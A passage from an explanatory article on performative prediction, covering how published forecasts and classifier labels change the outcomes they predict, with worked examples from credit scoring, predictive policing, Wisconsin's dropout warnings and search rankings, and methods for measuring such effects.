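If the hospital can treat only one group, treating the fast-growing tumours results in 65 deaths in total, and treating the slow-growing ones results in 90. The original model supported treating the slow-growing tumours because it showed only the first column.

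Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want the same for sentencing. A tool would estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending after prison and after alternatives such as probation. If the estimates were similar, a judge could be more confident that the risk doesn't depend on the sentence. If prison raised the risk, the defence could use that to argue against a prison sentence.

Some decisions can be made without modelling the effects of the action. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so a weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Some economists have argued that many policy problems are similar. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues disagree in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They analysed algorithms that make decisions about individuals and found no case where the designer could identify the best action without modelling its effects.

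The second column of the table is hard to fill in. The hospital had always treated everyone, so its records can't show what happens to untreated patients. If doctors had treated only some patients, the records would contain both outcomes, but the doctors might have withheld treatment from patients who looked frail. A model without data on frailty would then wrongly attribute deaths caused by frailty to the lack of treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that designers need either large randomised trials with detailed information about each patient, or records that plausibly include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. In sentencing, there may also be few similar defendants who received each sentence, because sentences vary in length as well as type.

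Even correct predictions are hard to check, because the hospital never learns what would have happened under the option it didn't choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that standard ways of rewarding accurate forecasters can fail as a result. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying with treatment and a 95% chance without it, and the forecaster loses points equal to the squared error of whichever forecast the hospital can check. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to treat the patient and loses 0.25 points on average. A forecaster who falsely puts the risk with treatment at 99% leads the doctor to withhold treatment and loses only about 0.05 points on average, because death without treatment is easier to predict. The paper's proposed solutions include tying the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns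 out.

Separate predictions also miss any effect that doesn't come through the treatment, such as the fall in late payments among student borrowers who saw their credit scores.

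## Why do better data and higher accuracy not remove the effect?

When a model's predictions affect outcomes, the population it describes depends on the model, and even perfect records show only how people behaved under some earlier rule. Designers usually suspect the data when a model predicts badly, since the records may leave people out or contain too few cases. Collecting better records makes the model more accurate when the population would be the same without it.

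In the credit bureau example from the first section, lenders charge a group of borrowers more when the bureau predicts more defaults, and a published prediction of p leads to a default rate of 0.2 + 0.5p. Before the bureau publishes anything, 20% default. If its records miss a quarter of those defaults, they show a rate of 15%, and better records would correct this to 20%. But once the bureau publishes 20%, 30% default. Data on a million more borrowers would make the 20% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

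### Retraining until the prediction comes true

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. The bureau sees that 30% defaulted and publishes a prediction of 30%, after which 35% default. It then publishes 35%, and 37.5% default. The predictions rise in smaller and smaller steps towards 40%, the only prediction that matches the default rate it leads to.

Perdomo and colleagues built a general framework for this process. A loss function, ℓ(θ; z), measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits a single case z. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss over a population D. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on D(θ), the population it produces:

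PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data from its own deployment at least as well as any other model would. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. If deploying a model doesn't affect the population, the two definitions are equivalent.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

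ε < γ / β.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, or how far the population moves when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by d, their populations differ by at most ε × d. The distance between populations is the least average amount by which you would have to alter the cases to turn one population into the other. Raising the bureau's prediction by 10 percentage points makes 5 more borrowers in 100 default, so ε is 0.5.
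- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best fit. When γ is large, the data pin the best model down firmly.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss, or how much its slope can change when a case changes. When β is small, new data pull only weakly on the model.

If the bureau's loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1, which the example meets. The theorem also shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. That factor is one half here, so the bureau's error shrinks from 20 points to 10, 5 and 2.5.

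The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. A bureau that starts by predicting 0% moves to 20% and then 30%, while one that starts at 60% moves to 50% and then 45%. The gap between them halves with each retraining, from 60 points to 30 and then 15, so they must converge on the same prediction.

Retraining can fail if people respond more strongly to predictions. Suppose a high prediction brings borrowers help instead of extra charges, and the default rate becomes 0.88 − 1.2p, or zero if that is negative, where p is the predicted rate. A prediction of 40% would still come true. But a bureau that starts by predicting 45% will move to 34%, then 47%, 31% and 50%, and eventually swing between 0% and 88%. Moving only halfway towards each new default rate would work better, taking the prediction from 45% to 39.5% and then 40.05%.

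Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a designer who collects more data between releases needs fewer releases to reach the stable model, but more data in total. The additional data does not change which model is stable.

### Passing every test

Once the bureau publishes its prediction of 40%, new data will keep confirming it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the designer gets no feedback that contradicts the model. But the data come only from borrowers who faced that prediction, so the bureau can't use them to learn what would have happened under a different prediction.

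| Published prediction | Default rate that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.26 |

The performatively optimal prediction is 0%, although 20% of people default when it is used. It is optimal because it leads to fewer defaults, and outcomes are easier to predict in a group where 20% default than in one where 40% do. An auditor who checked it against the resulting data would reject it and recommend predicting 20%. The same auditor would approve the stable prediction of 40%, under which twice as many people default.

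Optimal models are also hard to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a designer can check whether a model is stable by looking at that model and its data, but can show that it is optimal only by considering how every other model would perform on the data its own use would produce.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a designer who knows how sensitive the data are can at least rule some models out. Suppose the bureau is publishing 40% and knows that ε is at most 0.5. On current borrowers, a prediction of 100% would have an average squared error of 0.60. The change in borrowers' behaviour could reduce that by at most 0.30, to 0.30, which is still above the present error of 0.24, so the bureau needn't try it. A prediction of 0% would have an error of 0.40 on current borrowers, but this could fall to 0.20, so the bureau can't rule it out without more information.

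### Learning about people or steering them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now. Reducing it is *learning*, the usual aim of machine learning. The term in brackets is the change in the model's error caused by changing the people, and reducing it is *steering*.

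Suppose lenders react more strongly than before, so that the default rate is 0.2 + 0.8p, and the bureau currently predicts 0%.

| New prediction | Error on current borrowers | Change from steering | Error after publication | Default rate after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.16 | +0.10 | 0.26 | 36% |
| 100% | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 100% |

A prediction of 20% fits current borrowers best but becomes less accurate once it is public. The public prediction with the lowest error is that everybody will default, because publishing it makes everybody default. A bureau that knew this and cared only about error would ruin all its borrowers. If the bureau did not know this and retrained every year, it would reach the same result more slowly, predicting 20%, 36%, 49% and so on towards 100%. The 100% prediction is optimal only in that it minimises the loss the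 designer chose.

A credit bureau could reach zero error by identifying borrowers who were always going to default, or by giving borrowers scores that cause them to default. Similarly, a video site may get better at predicting what people watch by learning their tastes or by narrowing them. Its error rate can't distinguish between the two because it is calculated only from what people watched after seeing the recommendations.

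How far a firm can steer people depends on its *performative power*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A firm with no performative power can only learn from the data. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. The bureau's forecasts affect outcomes only because lenders use them.

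### When the designer foresees the response

A designer who retrains a model may never realise that it is changing people's behaviour. Penn and Patty contrast this unintended feedback with their own framework, in which the designer anticipates how people will respond and chooses the best rule given those responses.

In Penn's running example, the cutoff of −0.4 that results when the designer can't commit is performatively stable because it is the most accurate rule for the population it produces, while the negative threshold is performatively optimal if the loss is the share of wrong labels.

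Retraining the classifier each year wouldn't stabilize compliance. Suppose 23% of people comply at first, and each year the designer adopts the cutoff that would have been most accurate for the previous year's population. If people know each new cutoff, compliance goes from 23% to 58%, 86%, 38%, 83%, 44% and 87%. It never settles, because high compliance in one year leads to a lenient cutoff the next, which lowers compliance again.

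*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes the data shift smoothly when the model changes, while most other models of strategic behaviour start from what people want. The smoothness assumption covers a borrower who pays a higher rate without hearing of the model, but it gives the designer no way to work out the response in advance. The assumption can also fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if people are perfectly rational, their response to a cutoff has sharp jumps, and that a stable model may not exist once some people don't respond strategically.

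The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long people have had to get used to it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework compares models only with each other, not with the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. We can say that the bureau's 40% forecast caused half the defaults only because the example specifies what would have happened without a forecast.

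### When only the record changes

A model can also appear to confirm itself without changing what it predicts. If two districts have the same amount of crime but police patrol one more, police will find more crime there, and a model trained on their records will direct more patrols there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists this kind of loop separately from those that change outcomes. A lender that has repayment records only for the loans it approved is missing data, but it changes the outcome if its high rates cause borrowers to default.

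*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, compared drug arrests with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Their estimates showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city.

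Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police, on Oakland's records for each day of 2011. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. They also simulated police finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places then rose further above those for everywhere else. They concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

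The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. The company also told Mic that it doesn't forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but the company thereby concedes that the problem would arise with data shaped by selective enforcement.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If crime is equally common in both districts, the shares of the two colours settle at a random level, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. If the police find crime on 10% of visits to one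 district and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually spend all their time in the second, though patrols in proportion to crime would give it only about 52%.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation eventually sent it all of them. Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because those crimes enter the record wherever the police are. If reported crimes get the same weight as crimes police discover, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols. This assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere.

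The paper's remedy is to discard a larger share of the incidents found in heavily patrolled places. Suppose police make 900 visits to one district and 100 to another, and find a crime on 10% of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. If they randomly drop 90% of the incidents from the first and 10% from the second, 9 remain in each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this method brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio on average, although they still varied a lot.

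Better data help here because the crimes happened whether or not anyone recorded them. An independent survey, or a log of where officers went, can bring a model's estimates closer to the true crime rates. Similar data would not help the credit bureau, because its records of defaults were already accurate when it published the 20% figure. Even for crime, Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may not work if reporting is skewed by area, and there is considerable evidence that it is.

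Patrols may change both how much crime occurs and how much of it police record. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, which developers of the software co-wrote, found that patrols guided by an algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Suppose an area has 100 crimes, of which police would normally record 30. If extra patrols prevent 7 crimes but lead police to record 40% of the rest, the record rises to about 37. That increase makes the forecast look self-fulfilling, even though the patrols it prompted prevented some of the predicted crime.

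### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, Chicago's police department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. The model behind the list estimated each person's risk of being murdered by counting how many people they had been arrested with who later became homicide victims, along with similar links one step further away. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the programme for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Commanders received little guidance, and most simply told officers to make contact with the people listed.

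Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with others who had similar arrest records and social connections. Over the next year, being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone was shot or killed. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims were on it. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That estimate rests on 9 arrests among people on the list and 5 in the comparison group, and its margin of error runs from about 1.2 times to nearly 7 times. The evaluation also tested five outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

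If the effect is real, the list might have provoked shootings or helped police make arrests. Saunders and colleagues couldn't use dates to tell which, because they knew the date of the shooting for only 5 of the 9 arrests. They think a rise in shootings is unlikely, partly because nobody they interviewed mentioned one. The police department told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The extra contact with police explained almost none of the increase in arrests, which fits the department's account.

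Using the list this way could help police solve real crimes and still distort the data. Suppose people on the list and a similar group off it each commit 20 shootings. Because police check the list first, they solve 10 of the first group's shootings and 5 of the second's. A model trained on arrests would then rate the listed group as twice as dangerous. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure counts arrests, it may include some people who were caught because police checked the list. Recording which investigations began with the list could help correct for this.

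### A problem to solve or a permanent condition?

Researchers disagree about whether designers should try to remove performativity. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat it mainly as a technical problem of finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models produce. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports Khosrowi's distinction between a mitigation view, in which designers should counteract the effect by modelling people's responses, and an appraisal view, in which the effect may be useful. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. Mitigation can lose benefits, such as a warning that keeps a student in school, while appraisal can let designers' values shape a model until nobody trusts its predictions.

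In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) reject the search for an equilibrium. Drawing on years of work with governments, they argue that performativity is the basic condition of all applied machine learning. An organisation, its model and the people it serves keep changing together, so the best model now may not be the best later. Some systems are also meant to change the outcomes they predict. For example, a police department that scores its own officers for their risk of misconduct wants supervisors to step in and prevent it.

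Critics are right that an equilibrium has no merit in itself. The bureau's stable forecast of 40% was the most self-consistent one available, and it doubled the number of defaults. But the objection is weaker against performative optimality, which doesn't require the model to be stable. The mathematics is also useful to an organisation that never expects to reach an equilibrium, because it shows when retraining is likely to make predictions swing more widely instead of improving them.

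De Unánue and Sobrino propose judging a model by whether its effects are better than those of the organisation's current practice. This standard is far easier to meet than optimality, since it means comparing two policies instead of every possible model. It still requires causal evidence, because an organisation that has replaced its old practice can no longer see what that practice would have achieved.

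## How can the effect of a classification be measured?

A classifier's effect is hard to measure because its label usually depends entirely on a person's features. Suppose a school flags every student who missed more than 20 days last year and offers them extra help. Of the flagged students, 60% graduate, compared with 95% of the rest. The flag may have made no difference to the flagged students' graduation rate, the help may have raised it from 50%, or the flag may have discouraged them and lowered it from 70%. The school's records fit all three explanations equally well. More years of records wouldn't settle the question, because they would never include an unflagged student who missed 25 days.

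*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved that if a model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features, its records alone can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. To separate them, a researcher has to either change how predictions are assigned or assume something about how outcomes vary.

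### Assigning labels at random

The most direct way to measure a label's effect is to assign some labels at random. *Actions Have Consequences*, by Brandon Gower-Winter and Georg Krempl, describes a test that a designer can run before training any model. The designer gives each person one of two labels by coin toss, then compares the outcomes of the two groups. As with the random tax audits, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the label.

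To decide what is too large, the researcher can calculate a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the two groups' outcomes move apart. If the label has no effect, the statistic exceeds 3.841 only 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat a higher value as evidence of an effect. Suppose N people get each label, the outcome occurs at rates α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, and s = α₀ + α₁. If the observed rates match the true ones exactly, the statistic is

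χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / (s(2 − s)).

Gower-Winter and Krempl set this equal to 3.841 and solve for the number of people needed:

N = 3.841 × s(2 − s) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²).

This number is too low for most purposes. With this many people, the expected result is exactly at the threshold, so random variation will leave the actual result below it about half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which takes about twice as many people.

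| Outcome rates under the two labels | People per group by the formula | People per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 46 | 94 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,380 |
| 30% and 31% | 16,300 | 33,300 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects that are too small to detect with the number of people available. With 100 people per group and an outcome rate of 30% under one label, the region includes every rate from 30% to about 43% under the other.

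They knew of no dataset collected to study outcome performativity, so they tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it only about half the time in samples of 100,000. An item's place on a page isn't a prediction about a person, so this result is better evidence of how the test performs than of how labels affect people.

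The test can also miss an effect completely. If a label raises the chance of the outcome by 10 percentage points for half the group and lowers it by 10 for the other half, the average doesn't change. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their test can therefore detect an effect but can't rule one out.

Random labels also give people no reason to change their behaviour to earn or avoid a label, so the test measures only what happens after labels are assigned. To measure the earlier behaviour as well, a researcher has to randomise the rule instead of the labels, for example by announcing a strict cutoff in some towns and a lenient one in others.

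Education researchers have also randomized whole schools. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that the US Department of Education ran in 2014 in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. About half the schools, chosen at random, adopted an early warning system for dropout. After a year, slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems also reduced course failure. This kind of trial does not require giving anyone a false label. However, because this one randomized 73 schools rather than 38,000 individual students, ordinary differences between schools can hide a modest effect.

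### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Many classifiers assign labels almost at random to people who score close to a cutoff. If a school flags students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 0.785, a student who scores 0.784 gets the flag and one who scores 0.786 doesn't, although the two are practically identical. In a *regression discontinuity design*, the researcher uses this by fitting one line relating scores to outcomes just below the cutoff and another just above it, and treating the gap between the lines at the cutoff as the effect of the label. Chen and Shapiro's study of prison security levels relied on the same idea.

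The design assumes that outcomes would change smoothly with the score without the label, and that nobody can move a score across the cutoff to the preferred side. Researchers can partly check these assumptions by looking for an unusual number of scores just past the cutoff and by comparing the backgrounds of people on each side.

Even a perfect study of this kind measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. The flag might raise graduation from 80% to 84% there but do nothing for a student with a score of 0.3, whose problems may be too serious for the school to fix. The result would help a school decide whether to move the cutoff slightly, but not whether to scrap the system. The design also misses anything that affects students on both sides of the cutoff equally, such as working harder because they know the school is watching. And if teachers can see the scores, they may treat students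 with 0.784 and 0.786 alike regardless of label, so the jump at the cutoff could be zero even if the scores influence teachers a great deal.

### Learning from past predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang ask when ordinary records are enough. Their method is to train a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's features and from the first model's prediction. If it works, the designer can ask the second model what would happen to the same person under a different prediction. They identify three situations in which it can work:

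- The first model's predictions were partly random, for example because the designer added noise to protect privacy.
- The predictions were labels, so that they jumped at a cutoff while everything else changed smoothly. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the designer has to assume that the label's effect doesn't depend on a person's features.
- The predictions varied with the features in a more complicated way than the outcome would have by itself.

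As an example of the last situation, suppose debt is measured from 0 to 1, and a borrower's chance of default is half their debt plus half the bank's prediction. If the bank predicts a chance equal to the debt, a borrower with a debt of 0.5 has a 50% chance of default. The bank would see the same result if debt alone determined default. But if the bank predicts the square of the debt, the same borrower has a 37.5% chance, while borrowers with debts of 0 and 1 have chances of 0% and 100%. Plotted against debt, these default rates form a curve. If the bank is sure that debt by itself has a straight-line effect, the curve must come from its predictions.

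The bank cannot check that assumption in the same records, because a curved effect of debt would look identical. Partly random predictions don't require the assumption, so they are much better evidence.

In simulations based on census data, the second model worked well in each of the three situations. When none of them applied, including the prediction made the model less accurate than leaving the prediction out, because the model attributed all of the features' effects to the prediction. The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. It requires the organisation to have saved its predictions, which few public datasets include.

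### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Perdomo and colleagues used both a cutoff design and a second model to study Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. From 2012 to 2023, the state used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate their chance of graduating on time, and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. The study covers about 215,000 students who had reached eighth grade and whose later outcomes were known.

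The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But these differences don't show whether the labels helped anyone, because they could have been just as large if no teacher had ever seen the labels.

To measure the effect of a label, Perdomo and colleagues looked at districts that used the system and compared students whose scores were within 0.01 of the cutoff between two labels.

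| Change in label | Students compared | Estimated change in graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the results are also consistent with no effect. Doubling the width of the band around the high-risk line reduced the estimate to 2.4 points.

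The uncertainty is large because fewer than 1% of the students were close enough to the high-risk line to be included in the estimate. The design also requires estimating how graduation varies with the score on each side of the line, which makes it less precise than a randomised trial of the same size. If the state had assigned labels to those 1,888 students by coin toss, the margin of error would have been about 3.5 points instead of nearly 7, and a gain of 4.8 points would have been clearly distinguishable from zero.

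The second model showed no effect of the predictions either. Adding the state's predictions to the students' features barely improved how well it ranked students (the AUC rose from 0.862 to 0.863). This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the predictions varied independently of the features only when the state retrained its model each year, and that variation may have been too small or not really random.

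The state's scores were also too pessimistic, by far more than successful warnings could explain. Successful warnings would raise graduation rates above the predicted ones, but White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, and neither estimate in the table comes close to a 45-point effect.

The results may be weak because schools didn't know what to do with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on what schools did. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the extra help failed or schools never gave it.

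Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as class size and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk. Of the students selected with individual data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those selected with school and district data. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping 1,000 students from either group produces 50 more graduates.

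That argument holds only if the help works equally well for both groups, which the study couldn't test. Students chosen based on their schools had better attendance and higher test scores, so they might be easier to help. But the simpler model overlooks struggling students in good schools. Its main advantage is that it points to help for whole schools, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts, and the state didn't need individual predictions to find them.

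### How far can a search engine steer its users?

The Wisconsin study measured the effect of a label that already existed. A regulator may also want to know how much a company *could* change people's behaviour. The previous section introduced performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. To calculate it, an investigator chooses a group of people, an outcome z and a set of changes the firm could make. If a₀ is the current algorithm and a is an alternative, then

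performative power = the maximum over a of the average of |z(a₀) − z(a)|.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this for online search without help from the search companies. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. It recorded which position the participant clicked but not what they searched for. Over five months it collected 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

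| Change to Google's page | Fall in clicks on the result Google ranked first |
|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | 44% |
| Swap it with the third result | 63% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and a shopping box | 44% |
| Add ads and a shopping box, and swap it with the second result | 66% |

In the first row, the result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The estimates in the last three rows are less certain because they come from the 3.2% of searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. The extension could hide boxes and ads but couldn't add them, so the experiment compared searches where they were hidden with the rest.

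These figures are lower bounds on performative power because the experiment tested only a few small changes and because a fall in total clicks can understate how many people acted differently. If a swap stops 30 of 100 people from clicking a result and leads 10 others to click it, clicks fall by 20, but 40 people acted differently.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Someone judging a search engine's ranking by clicks could therefore find support for several different rankings. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

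The experiment was designed with a real case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt use an example to show what their results could mean for a rival service. Suppose the rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while it is one of the top two results. If Google can divert about 53% of those visitors, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. The 70% is an assumption, while the 80% is close to the top of the range the Commission reported, which was up to 82% for such services.

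The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical. However, the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The bigger uncertainty is how long the effect would last. The experiment changed individual searches, and the researchers assumed that one altered page doesn't affect how people use the next. If Google permanently put worse results first, some users might learn to scroll down or switch to another search engine.

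### When random labels could do harm

Swapping two search results wastes a few seconds of someone's time at most, whereas a random prognosis could lead to a coma patient's death if doctors acted on it. The limits on randomisation are less clear between these extremes. The Mexican bank described earlier randomised its interest rates, although Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang say that regulation of lenders currently prevents researchers from observing random credit predictions, which would mean random interest rates. California also randomised the scoring system that helped decide which prisons new inmates went to.

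A test for a small harm can hurt more people than a test for a large one. Suppose an unfavourable label raises a borrower's chance of default from 30% to 50%. A test needs to give the label to 94 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, and about 19 of them default because of it. If the label raises the chance of default only to 35%, a test with the same chance of detection needs to give it to about 1,380 people and causes about 69 defaults.

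A bank that applies the second label to 22,000 customers without testing it still causes about 1,100 defaults, and may never find out. *Actions Have Consequences* suggests that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model if its effects are subtle, a trial would be too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect them. That seems reasonable for a system that replaces nothing. But if the alternative is a loan officer or a judge working from intuition, nobody has measured the effects of those decisions either.

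An evaluator can often learn a lot without randomly giving anyone a label that could hurt them. If a school has 100 tutoring places and 200 students who need one, it can draw lots, which many people would consider fair. A bank can offer the standard rate to a random few of the customers it would normally charge more, so that nobody pays more because of the experiment. A court or hospital could randomise only the cases closest to its cutoff, where it has the least reason to prefer one decision over the other. If even that is unacceptable, a government can introduce a system district by district in random order, or researchers can study an existing cutoff.

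All of these methods take time. A label given in eighth grade can't affect a graduation rate until four years later, and by then the state may have replaced the model. The organisation therefore needs to save each prediction and label, the version of the model that produced it, and what staff did in response. Wisconsin had kept nearly a decade of predictions, which made the study possible. But without a record of what schools did, the study couldn't show which kinds of help were worth paying for.

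## Who should set the objective and the stakes?

We can't decide what a classifier should be for just by measuring its effects. A government can regulate the data a designer uses, the accuracy the designer must reach, the stakes attached to the label, or the objective itself. Penn and Patty observe that democracies mostly regulate the stakes. For example, some governments stop landlords from rejecting tenants over their credit scores but don't tell the scoring company how to calculate those scores.

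The next table applies each intervention to two designers in Penn's example population, where the stakes start at 5. One designer wants accurate labels and the other wants revenue from fines. Both keep to the rule they announce.

| Intervention | Compliance, accuracy designer | Compliance, revenue designer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 23% |
| Data: halve the noise in the signal | 97% | 23% |
| Accuracy: require 75% correct labels | 13% | 23% |
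| Stakes: double them | 96% | 23% |
| Objective: pursue compliance instead | 88% | 88% |

Better data help a lot if the designer uses them. With a clearer signal, the designer who maximizes accuracy makes the fewest errors by getting nearly everyone to comply. Better data have no effect when the designer maximizes revenue, because that designer fines everyone regardless of the signal.

The accuracy requirement doesn't affect either designer, because both of their rules already meet it. It would constrain only a designer who wanted safety, because that designer's best cutoff labels just 69% of people correctly.

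Changing the objective is the only intervention that works on both, but a legislature can't dictate what a firm wants. It can only change what the firm gains or ban rules that penalise good behaviour, and such a ban would still let the revenue designer fine everyone.

### When a majority sets the stakes

Penn and Patty model a community that votes on the stakes. Rewards and fines must balance, so the money some members pay goes to others. Each person would gain the same amount, t, from other people's compliance if compliance rose from nobody to everybody. The designer picks the rule that best serves its own objective given the stakes, and the voters pick the stakes they like best given the rule.

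Let k be the stakes multiplied by the incentive gap, which is how much complying is worth to a person, and let F(k) be the share who comply. Because the payments balance, someone whose cost of complying is c gets on average

k × (1 − F(k)) + t × F(k) − c

by complying, and

−k × F(k) + t × F(k)

by not complying. The rule and the stakes affect these amounts only through k. If the designer halves the incentive gap, the voters can therefore cancel the change by doubling the stakes.

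People who plan to comply want a high k, though not so high that hardly anyone is left to pay the fines. People who don't plan to comply want a lower k. Everyone in a group has the same ideal k, whatever complying costs them, and the voter with the median cost decides which group wins.

Suppose t is 1 in Penn's population. About 55% of people then want a k of 1.68, at which 82% would comply, and the rest want a k of 0.17, at which 28% would. The majority gets its way under any rule that uses the signal:

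| Who gets the favourable label | Compliance if stakes are fixed at 5 | Stakes the voters choose | Compliance at those stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals above 0.5 | 88% | 4.4 | 82% |
| Signals above 2 | 47% | 12.4 | 82% |
| Signals below −1.4 | 13% | About −23 | 82% |
| Everyone, or nobody | 23% | Any | 23% |

In the third row, the voters defeat a negative threshold by turning the "favourable" label into a fine. This leaves the designer to choose between the voters' 82% compliance and the 23% compliance under a rule that ignores the signal.

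The majority's choice isn't necessarily good for the community. If t is 0.5 instead of 1, the middle voter switches sides and compliance falls to 18%, which is lower than with no classifier. Penn and Patty prove that setting k equal to t maximizes total welfare, because people then comply whenever their cost is less than the benefit to others. That would give 60% compliance when t is 1 and 40% when it is 0.5. Majority choice produces too much compliance in the first case and too little in the second, and in this model it always misses the optimum in one direction or the other.

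### Disabling a rule

A predatory designer, who gains only by penalising people who didn't comply, wants less compliance, while the majority with t at 1 wants more. If the voters reward the favourable label, the designer gives it to people with low signals, and if they respond by making the label a fine, the designer switches to people with high signals. In the only stable outcome, the designer penalises everyone and the voters set the stakes at zero. The rule then can't do any harm, but compliance is 23% instead of the 82% the majority wanted.

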